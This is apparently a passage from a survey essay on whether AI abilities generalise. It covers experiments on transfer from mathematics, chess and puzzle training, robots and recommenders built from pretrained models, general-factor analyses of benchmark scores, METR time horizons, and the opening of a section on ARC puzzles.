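A stricter control is a second copy of the model that trains for as long on something other than A. Without it, nobody can tell whether A in particular helped or any extra training would have. For example, a model may know the right answer but fail a test because it doesn't put the answer where the marking software looks for it, and practice on almost any set of questions can fix that.

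A transfer ratio expresses the result as one number:

transfer ratio = relative gain on B ÷ relative gain on A

If the score on A rises from 50 to 60, a relative gain of 20%, and the score on B rises from 50 to 51, a relative gain of 2%, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1. When A has improved, a ratio of 1 means B improved by the same proportion, 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means B got worse.

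The ratio is easy to misread, because relative gains depend on the starting score. If B had risen from 5 to 6, the same one-point improvement would be a 20% gain and the ratio would be 1.0. The ratio also becomes very large when A barely improves, since the gain on A is the denominator.

### Training on mathematics

Both problems affect the best-known study of this kind, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. Another learned to imitate long, correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

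| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
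| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

For reinforcement learning, Huan and colleagues report a transfer ratio of 0.80 to other reasoning tasks and 0.29 to tasks that need little reasoning. The first ratio drops to about 0.15 without the planning test, and the second drops to about 0.05 without the conversation test. The original model scored 10.7% on the planning test's multiple-choice questions, which is probably worse than guessing, while every trained copy scored between 65% and 70% whatever its training method. The original model therefore probably had trouble giving answers in the expected form. The reinforcement-learning model still gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, which is substantial given that its reinforcement learning used only mathematics.

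A third copy imitated shorter solutions and had a ratio of 7.4 for other reasoning tasks, by far the highest of the three. It had learned the least mathematics, with an average relative gain of only 18%, while its planning score rose sharply, as the others' did.

Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning, and Huan and colleagues found that it also changed the model's behaviour more. On one algebra puzzle, reinforcement learning changed the model's ranking of 15 tokens in its answer, and imitation changed 390. The imitation-trained copy also filled its reasoning with "Wait" and "Hmm" when asked to write a resignation email. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model found for itself, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's habits. But the imitation run also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which made the adjustments at each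 step larger, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The same pattern appears in a wider set of published models, where all nine that had learned by imitation got worse at tasks needing little reasoning and five of the six that had used reinforcement learning got better.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, programming, or fields that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine. They first removed any training problem that appeared in their 16 tests. No copy improved significantly on the other domains taken together. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in the other two domains combined, because it improved in programming but lost more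 on knowledge questions. With the same mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from. On average, the 18 gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 in others. Results varied widely. One model gained 30 points in its training domains and lost 23 elsewhere, another gained about 25 in both, and eight got worse even in the domains they had trained on. Developers had trained these models in many different ways, so the controlled runs are better evidence.

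The two groups probably disagree partly because their models had different earlier training. Huan and colleagues' model had been trained only on text and not to answer requests, so almost any further training could help it do that. Hu and colleagues' model had already been trained to reason by imitating a stronger one, which left less room for general improvement. The groups also average their results differently. Huan and colleagues average relative gains, so tests with low starting scores dominate, while Hu and colleagues count every problem equally, so the largest tests dominate. Together, the results suggest that mathematics training helps moderately with programming and science, and hardly at all with tasks that depend on knowledge.

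### Chess, puzzles and chat

Researchers can test whether chess training improves a language model's other skills, which a chess-only program doesn't have. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that models trained on chess improved at AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and at ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and a small gain could be luck. *ChessArena* also reports a more convincing experiment, which kept the total at about 10,000 training examples while changing the mixture, so adding chess meant removing some mathematics or programming. Models with chess in the mixture did better on a programming test than models without it.

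In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate endless new puzzles of more than 100 types, which prevents a model from memorising the answers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one category of puzzle, and tested them on other categories. Training on games raised the score in algebra from 23.8% to 45.6% and in a category called cognition from 11.6% to 24.7%. It lowered the score on puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC from 6.5% to 4.3%, and training on algebra lowered that score by a similar amount. Drops that small may be noise, but there was no sign of a gain on these puzzles, which are the closest of the categories to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

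Strangely, practice on games helped much more with algebra than with a game left out of training, where the score in a separate test rose only from 0% to 3.3%. If the model had learned a skill that games and algebra share, games should have benefited at least as much. It may instead have learned something more basic, such as working step by step and stating a final answer clearly, which helps most in subjects where the model already has some ability. The training also gave a small reward for correct formatting, which the model learned almost immediately.

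Other experiments fit this explanation. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained a model on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. The model then scored 68.4% on a standard mathematics test, close to the 69.0% scored by the developer's own version, which had much broader training. Training on the puzzles often lowered the model's programming score. The model can't have learned algebra from a few thousand puzzles, so they must have made it better at using mathematics from its pretraining text.

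*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the questions a model practises on from the effect of how its answers are rewarded. Models that practised on ordinary chat requests, with a second network scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models that practised on mathematics with an automatic checker. This suggests that much of the gain from mathematics practice doesn't come from learning mathematics.

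The order of training matters too. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model that trained on mathematics before science scored 2.5 points higher in science than one that trained on science alone, while a model that trained on mathematics after science lost 12.9 points in science. A single figure for transfer from mathematics to science would hide the effect of order. Logic and puzzle tests gained much less from training in other domains, which the paper suggests is because such problems are rare in pretraining data.

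### Robots that start from vision-language models

Experiments in the opposite direction test how much broad training helps with a narrow task. The clearest cases are in robotics. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reviews how developers turn a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text, into a robot policy. They add a way to output movements, train the model on demonstrations from many robots, and then refine it on good demonstrations of a particular task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes two ways of producing the movements. OpenVLA divides each movement into steps and predicts them as tokens, as if they were words, while π0 adds a separate part to the network to generate continuous movements.

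Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) made this approach well known. It succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were missing from the robot data. Its predecessor RT-1, which had not started from a vision-language model, succeeded in 32%. RT-2 could follow instructions about things that appeared only in its web data, but it didn't learn any new movements from that data. Later that year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recorded attempts from 22 types of robot. A version of RT-2 trained on this data was about three times as successful as the original at skills that had appeared only in another robot's demonstrations. When the researchers removed that robot's data, much of the gain disappeared, which is good evidence that one robot's experience helped another.

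Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent controlled comparison in *VLM4VLA*. They trained the same networks on the same robot data, starting once from a vision-language model's pretrained parameters and once from random ones. In one simulated test, the robot attempts five tasks in a row and is scored on how many it completes. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.86 tasks when it started from pretrained parameters and 1.38 when it started from random ones. In a different simulator, its success rates were 48% and 16% respectively. Across three networks and both simulators, starting from pretrained parameters multiplied the score by between 2.3 and 3.8.

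This is a large effect, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the general start. A network with billions of parameters is a poor choice when there is only a small robot dataset and no pretrained model, and a smaller network designed for the job might have done better. The random start also removed everything the network had learned about seeing, so the experiment can't show that knowledge of language helped. Vision seems to matter more. Keeping the visual part of the network fixed during robot training cut the five-task score from 3.86 to 2.86, while keeping its word representations fixed made almost no difference.

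A better vision-language model also doesn't reliably make a better robot. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on general visual questions correlated with robot performance in one simulator but not in the other two. The smallest model they tested came last in one simulator and at or near the top in the others. They also gave models extra training on questions about robots, such as where to point or whether a grasp would succeed. One type of extra training improved scores on its own test by 60%, but no type improved control, and most made it slightly worse. The transfer ratio was therefore about zero or below. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) similarly found that training on robot questions did not change the average movement error when the model output only movements.

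Training a robot policy to move may help it more than training it to talk about movement. *LA4VLA* (2026) first trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on written instructions and recorded movements, with the images removed. It then succeeded more often on the final tasks than a policy that skipped this first stage, though both had the same training on those tasks.

Physical Intelligence tested its robot policy π0.5 (2025) in homes that were not in the training data, and retrained it with one source of data removed at a time. Leaving out data from other types of robot clearly hurt performance. Leaving out web images and text made little difference to ordinary chores, but the robot got worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object when asked. Every version still started from a pretrained vision-language model, so the comparison measures the value of continuing to train on web data, not the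 value of the initial pretraining.

### Recommenders that start from language models

A recommender seems less likely to benefit from general knowledge, because its log already records what millions of people chose. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit at YouTube. The team converted each video into a short sequence of tokens, so that a language model could recommend a video by generating its tokens. They then trained the same network four times, with or without the parameters of a pretrained Gemini model, and with or without an extra stage of training on viewing histories and video descriptions. The scores show how often the system's ten suggestions included the video the viewer watched next, using data from the day after the training data ended.

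| | Without the YouTube stage | With the YouTube stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Language model start | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from a language model instead of a random start improved the score by about 21% without the YouTube stage but only about 4% with it, and rounding makes the 4% uncertain. The YouTube stage improved the score from a random start by 42%. Its roughly 260 billion tokens included titles, captions and descriptions, so a network with a random start could also learn a good deal of language from it. Nearly everything useful in the language model could therefore also be learned from YouTube's own data.

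*MiniOneRec* (2025) reports a significant benefit from starting with a pretrained model on two smaller public datasets, as expected when there is less behaviour to learn from. General knowledge should be most useful for new items, which have titles and descriptions but no click history. In *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, Zhang (2026) tested several language-model recommenders on new items and new users, and found that larger models helped only marginally. He also points out that published systems often change model size, item representation and training method at once, which makes it hard to attribute their reported gains to any one of these.

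The difference between robots and recommenders makes sense if starting from a broadly trained model mostly makes up for missing data. It roughly triples success in simulation for robots, which have few demonstrations to learn from, but adds a few percent for YouTube, which has billions of views a day. The same pattern appeared within a single task on Cowling's robot arm, where the broadly trained π0.5 was ahead with 12 demonstrations but behind with 100. As companies collect more robot data, the advantage of starting from a vision-language model may therefore shrink for common tasks and remain mainly for rare ones.

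### One network for many tasks

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks by imitation, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. AlphaZero and MuZero, by contrast, needed a new network for each game. Gato reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of its tasks. This showed that one network can hold many skills, but 604 separate programs could achieve the same result. The more interesting question is whether learning the first 603 tasks makes the 604th easier to learn.

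DeepMind tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data and then giving the network a limited number of demonstrations of each. It compared a network that had trained on everything else with ones that had trained only on related tasks, only on text and images, or on nothing. The results varied a lot:

- On balancing a pole and on a simulated assembly task, the network with the broadest training learned best. Training only on text and images didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task harder to learn.
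- On collecting apples in a 3D maze, training on other mazes was enough, and the rest of the data added nothing. Text and images alone did help here, perhaps because the maze looks somewhat like a photograph.
- On the Atari game Boxing, no earlier training helped, and the network that started from nothing seemed to do best.

Gato therefore shows transfer between tasks that look or work alike, but little sign of a general ability to learn. A larger network might have done better, since these tests used a version with only 364 million parameters.

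Later agents did better on unfamiliar games. Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024) follows plain-language instructions, such as "climb the ladder", in commercial video games, using only the screen image, keyboard and mouse. Versions trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. Most of the instructions took about ten seconds to carry out, and many of the games share conventions for walking, looking around and opening menus, so this is transfer between similar games. SIMA 2 (2025), which is based on the language model Gemini, did better than the original in games that neither had trained on. Both the underlying model and the training changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to practice on more games.

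RoboCat (2023), a robot agent descended from Gato, gives a little more support to the idea that breadth helps learning. An early version succeeded 36% of the time on new tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A version with more varied training more than doubled that rate on the same tasks. This comparison is close to a test of the generalization-based route, which would measure whether a system needs fewer examples for a new task as its earlier training gets broader. But the later version also had more training data, and all of the tasks involved moving objects on a table.

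### Whether transfer runs mostly one way

Broad training helps with narrow tasks far more reliably than narrow training helps with broad ones. In every comparison, robots and recommenders built from a full general model did better than those trained from random weights, while training on a single domain often left other abilities unchanged or damaged them. Engineers expect this damage and try to measure or prevent it. For example, He and colleagues mixed ordinary text into YouTube's training data and tracked how much general language ability the model lost. Robot developers increasingly stop the training signal for movements from altering the underlying vision-language model, because it can degrade what the model already knows.

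The two directions aren't equally matched, though, because Qwen3's developers pretrained their models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Huan and colleagues then added 47,000 problems. The smaller round of training would probably have less influence whatever the subjects. The transfer ratio can't settle the matter either, because a network with random parameters starts near zero on general tasks, and a relative gain from zero is meaningless.

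A fair test would give the same starting model equal amounts of training in each domain, as Hu and colleagues did. The copy they trained on knowledge questions improved significantly at mathematics, while the copy trained on mathematics got worse at knowledge questions. They suggest that looser reasoning contains the skills that structured reasoning needs. But the knowledge copy also got worse at knowledge questions, so it can't have improved at mathematics by getting better at looser reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* found a clearer asymmetry. Practice on open-ended requests carried over to mathematics. But when an automatic checker supplied the reward, open-ended answers soon stopped improving, whatever questions the model practised on. The reward caused this, because a checker that marks answers right or wrong doesn't teach a model to write a helpful or well-judged reply.

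None of these experiments tests whether learning to fold laundry makes a robot better at intellectual work, or whether a feed ranker's training would help a language model reason. Anyone who treats progress in robots or recommenders as progress toward general intelligence has to argue either that skills transfer in this way or that the methods carry over even if the skills don't.

### Overlap, choice of tests and small models

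Pretraining data is the most serious problem for studies of language models. Hu and colleagues could remove test questions from their own 40,000 problems, but not from the trillions of tokens that the model was pretrained on. Even without any copied questions, the pretraining data covered all of the test domains. Training on one domain may then bring out knowledge of another that the model already had from pretraining, which looks the same as transfer. In the puzzle experiments of Stojanovski and colleagues, the same kinds of generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by only 1.1. The two models are about the same size, so what they learned earlier probably explains much of the difference.

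The tests also cover a narrow range. Nearly all consist of short questions with answers that a program can mark, because such tests are easy to run. Programming and science questions resemble mathematics questions in this respect, so they may exaggerate how far the benefits of learning mathematics spread. Running an office or comforting a patient would be a harder and more informative choice for domain B, but nobody has an easy way to score either.

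Finally, the controlled language model experiments used models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of 2026. Larger models might transfer more because they have more knowledge for training to bring out. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared different sizes of the same published models. Gains inside the training domain grew faster with size than gains outside it, but their largest model had only 32 billion parameters. The companies with much larger models train them on many domains together and rarely publish what happens when they leave one out. Researchers without access to those models could improve on the present evidence by using a model whose pretraining text is all public, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and an invented domain that doesn't appear in that text.

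## Statistics on whether abilities rise together

Researchers have mostly run transfer experiments on small language models, but published test scores cover hundreds of models, including some of the largest. Researchers can use these scores to check whether a model that does well on one kind of task usually does well on others. If scores rise together, a better result in mathematics is a reason to expect better results in law or programming, even if training on mathematics didn't cause those improvements.

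### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research since then. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. The general factor, the one dimension that accounts for most of what the scores share, typically explains 40–60% of the variation between people. It also predicts how people do at school and at work.

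Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real ability. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests may simply draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share about 36 skills, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, although nobody here has a general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is a theory. Thomson's objection is at least as strong for language models, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text.

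### How researchers calculate its share

To look for a general factor in language models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to a variance of 1, so *K* benchmarks have a total variance of *K*. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns, with squared weights adding up to 1, that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance is its variance divided by *K*.

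If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, each benchmark gets the same weight, 1/√*K*. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, so

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, the general factor explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance in scores. The share is still 60% at a correlation of 0.4, and 33% with no correlation. A small set of tests therefore makes the general factor look strong. With twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.4, the share is only 45%.

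Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). For the three benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, a one-factor model attributes 80% of the variation in each to the factor and 20% to the benchmark itself. A researcher could correctly report the general factor's share as 87% (the first component), 80% (the factor's share of all variation) or 100% (its share of the common variation). Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if they measure the same quantity.

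### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac published the first large study in 2024. Across the 591 models they studied, scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement", because they saw it as closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

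Later studies used different models and tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Krakauer's main set covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose operator tests all models in the same way. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks done with software tools.

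| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation (first component) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% of all variation (first component); 74.5% of common variation |

A configuration in Zhu's data is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once and entries are not all independent. This is a bigger problem on public leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many leaderboard entries are adapted or merged versions of a few base models. Four thousand such entries provide much less independent evidence than four thousand people would.

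Researchers agree much less about how many other factors there are. Zhu reports that Burnell and others found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. A common rule keeps only factors that explain more variation than random numbers in a table of the same size would. Using this rule, Zhu keeps one factor and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps up to three, although its first factor explains almost 70% of the variation.

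Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect answer that they had held back, this structure identified the correct one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Separate factors with no general factor also reached 95% but couldn't account for the correlations between benchmarks.

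Zhu found that within this set of tests, a single number predicts most of the variation in models' scores, even on the four work-like benchmarks. He predicted scores on each of those four from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically reliable with linear formulas, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the average did better than the factors. Under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

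### Later models are better at everything

The main objection to all these results is that the models come from different years. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, but only because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer language models are trained on more data, with more computation and better methods, than older ones. Even if developers improved the models' mathematics and programming by entirely separate means, both scores would rise from year to year, so they would correlate across all the models.

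This effect is large. In Krakauer's data, a model's release date alone explains from 47% of the variation in scores (school arithmetic) to 72% (graduate science). If those two benchmarks had nothing in common except release date, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. Five benchmarks that all correlated at 0.58 would have a first principal component that explained 66% of the variance. Release date alone could therefore produce what looks like a strong general factor.

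To remove this effect, researchers predict each score from the release date and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In Krakauer's data, this adjustment reduced the first component from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. In Zhu's data, it reduced the first factor's share of common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With one row per base model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

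When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a total of 19. He concludes that the apparent general ability is mostly a stand-in for model size. Hardy and colleagues also found that about 40% of the variation in scores was linked to size.

Kearns has shown that size matters a great deal, but the general factor could still be real. A car's acceleration, top speed and towing capacity all depend on engine power, and adjusting for power would weaken the correlations between them even though power is real. Similarly, if larger networks are better at nearly everything, size may be one of the causes of a general ability. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the variation in Kearns's main factor. Adjusting for release date has the same problem, because newer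 models really have improved and the adjustment removes that improvement along with any coincidental correlation.

The remaining correlations are good evidence that models unusually strong for their date or size tend to be strong in all areas, but they don't show that a single ability is responsible. A richer company can buy better training data for mathematics, law and programming separately, and its models would then be ahead in all three.

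### How the factor can fall and still dominate

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then declined. He divided the models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks within each period. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. He says companies at first all relied on larger networks and more data, then began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning or in using tools.

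The 64% is almost worthless as evidence, because if four models had unrelated random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variation on average. So few models can differ in only a few ways. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test. His five-benchmark comparison is better evidence. In it, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods, but each figure comes from only seven models.

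A fall like this can also happen when the models in a period become more alike. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to the benchmark, with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4, the benchmarks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component of four benchmarks explains 85% of the variance. If general ability has a variance of only 1 in a later group of models, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to about 63%, even though the abilities relate to each other in the same way. Something similar probably happened in Krakauer's data, because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods and some benchmarks were close to saturation.

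Zhu's dominant factor is compatible with this because he pooled weak and strong models released at different times, and used newer benchmarks that still separated them. Krakauer's pooled analysis gave a similar result. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the share on four benchmarks never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%. An overall score will therefore capture most of the difference between this year's models and those of three years ago, which is the kind of comparison Zhu made. It is less informative for a company choosing between three models released this month, a choice that resembles the comparisons in Krakauer's later periods.

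Krakauer also believes he has found trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But arithmetic almost guarantees this result. When five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the first component, removing it is much like subtracting a model's average from each of its five scores. The remainders add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The average correlation between five such remainders is about −1/4, whatever the models are like.

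Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with programming (0.53). This suggests that there are narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor, although 19 models are too few to establish what they are.

### One number for every model

The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, so an old model and a new one often have no test in common. They can still be compared through a third model that shares tests with each. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

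Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one half a unit below scores 27%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores.

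The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues admit this is false and defend it as the simplest place to start. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, a specialist model that scores 80% on one and 40% on the other gets the same capability as an all-rounder that scores 60% on both.

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. These differences support Krakauer's suspicion that companies specialise, and this evidence doesn't depend on dividing a few models into periods.

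A high overall fit is weaker evidence for a single ability, because measures that rise steadily over time will predict each other whether or not one ability underlies them. The index is a good summary of progress on the kinds of test it includes, but it is built on the assumption that abilities rise together, so it can't be used to prove that they do.

### Recommenders and robots are missing

None of these sets of tests includes ranking items for real users or controlling a physical robot. The closest task, "movie recommendation" in Kearns's set, is a multiple-choice question for a language model and involves no viewers or viewing history. A general factor found in language model tests therefore provides no evidence about whether recommenders or robots improve along with language models.

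Correlating scores on two tests requires systems that can take both, and LinkedIn's feed ranker can't answer a chemistry question. For robotics, researchers could turn many language models into robot policies, give each the same robot training, and check whether the better language models control robots better. The *VLM4VLA* experiments did this on a small scale in simulation, with mixed results.

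Even a language model can do well at a task in one form and much worse in another. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it was given only an image of the boxes, and 0.989 when it was also given a text description. People did well with either. Robots constantly have to work from images, so high scores on text are a poor guide to how well they will do.

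### Comparing the pace of progress across domains

Even when no system takes all the tests, researchers can still compare how fast different systems are improving, but only if they have a common unit. Human working time is one candidate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a range of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

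To estimate a horizon *h*, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(*t*/*h*)))

On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds at 35% of 200-minute tasks, 65% of 50-minute tasks and 86% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. Tasks that someone could safely hand over without checking are therefore much shorter than the horizon.

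METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the idea to nine existing benchmarks and to driving. The table gives its main results, for systems available by about mid-2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Pace of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
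| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | no comparable figure in the summary | about 0.6 doublings a year |

AI systems perform much better in some domains than in others. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, people took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. In one sample of failures on OSWorld, most involved clicking in the wrong place, even when the plan was sound. Computer use was roughly two years behind programming but was improving about as fast.

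The driving horizon grew much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, it takes five years to grow eightfold. A horizon that doubles every four months, a typical pace for programming in this comparison, grows that much in one year.

The driving estimate is rough, though. METR took the average distance between driver takeovers, as reported by Tesla owners and tracking apps, and converted it into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random once every 60 minutes on average, the car has a 50% chance of going about 42 minutes without one. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. The slow pace of one company's product is therefore only weak evidence of what current methods can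 do on the road.

METR also collected scores from RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, but its summary gives no time horizon for robots. A time horizon can't be calculated for recommenders, because nobody ranks posts by hand for a billion people, so there is no human time to compare with. Even among language model tests, a longer task isn't always harder. Video length was a poor measure of difficulty for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and still answered 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

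AI abilities were improving at least exponentially in every domain that METR could measure. Abilities rising together would produce this result, but so would separate efforts in each domain. METR warns that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that researchers may pick domains where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks test.

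METR (2026) combined its older software estimates with new ones from a revised set of tasks and again found an average doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still relies mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model could have a horizon of eight hours in programming and a few seconds in another field.

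## Tests built to measure generality

Most of the tests behind the general factor and METR's time horizons use familiar kinds of work, such as programming and exam questions, so developers can train for them. Chollet and his colleagues try to prevent this by inventing problems that nobody can have practised. Other researchers list the abilities that make up human intelligence and score a system on each.

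### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to drop the shapes to the bottom or erase everything except the largest one. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

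Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers to old puzzles don't help, and it comes with only a handful of examples, far too few for the usual kind of statistical learning. The puzzles contain no words and need only basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist, so a person and a machine should start with similar relevant knowledge.

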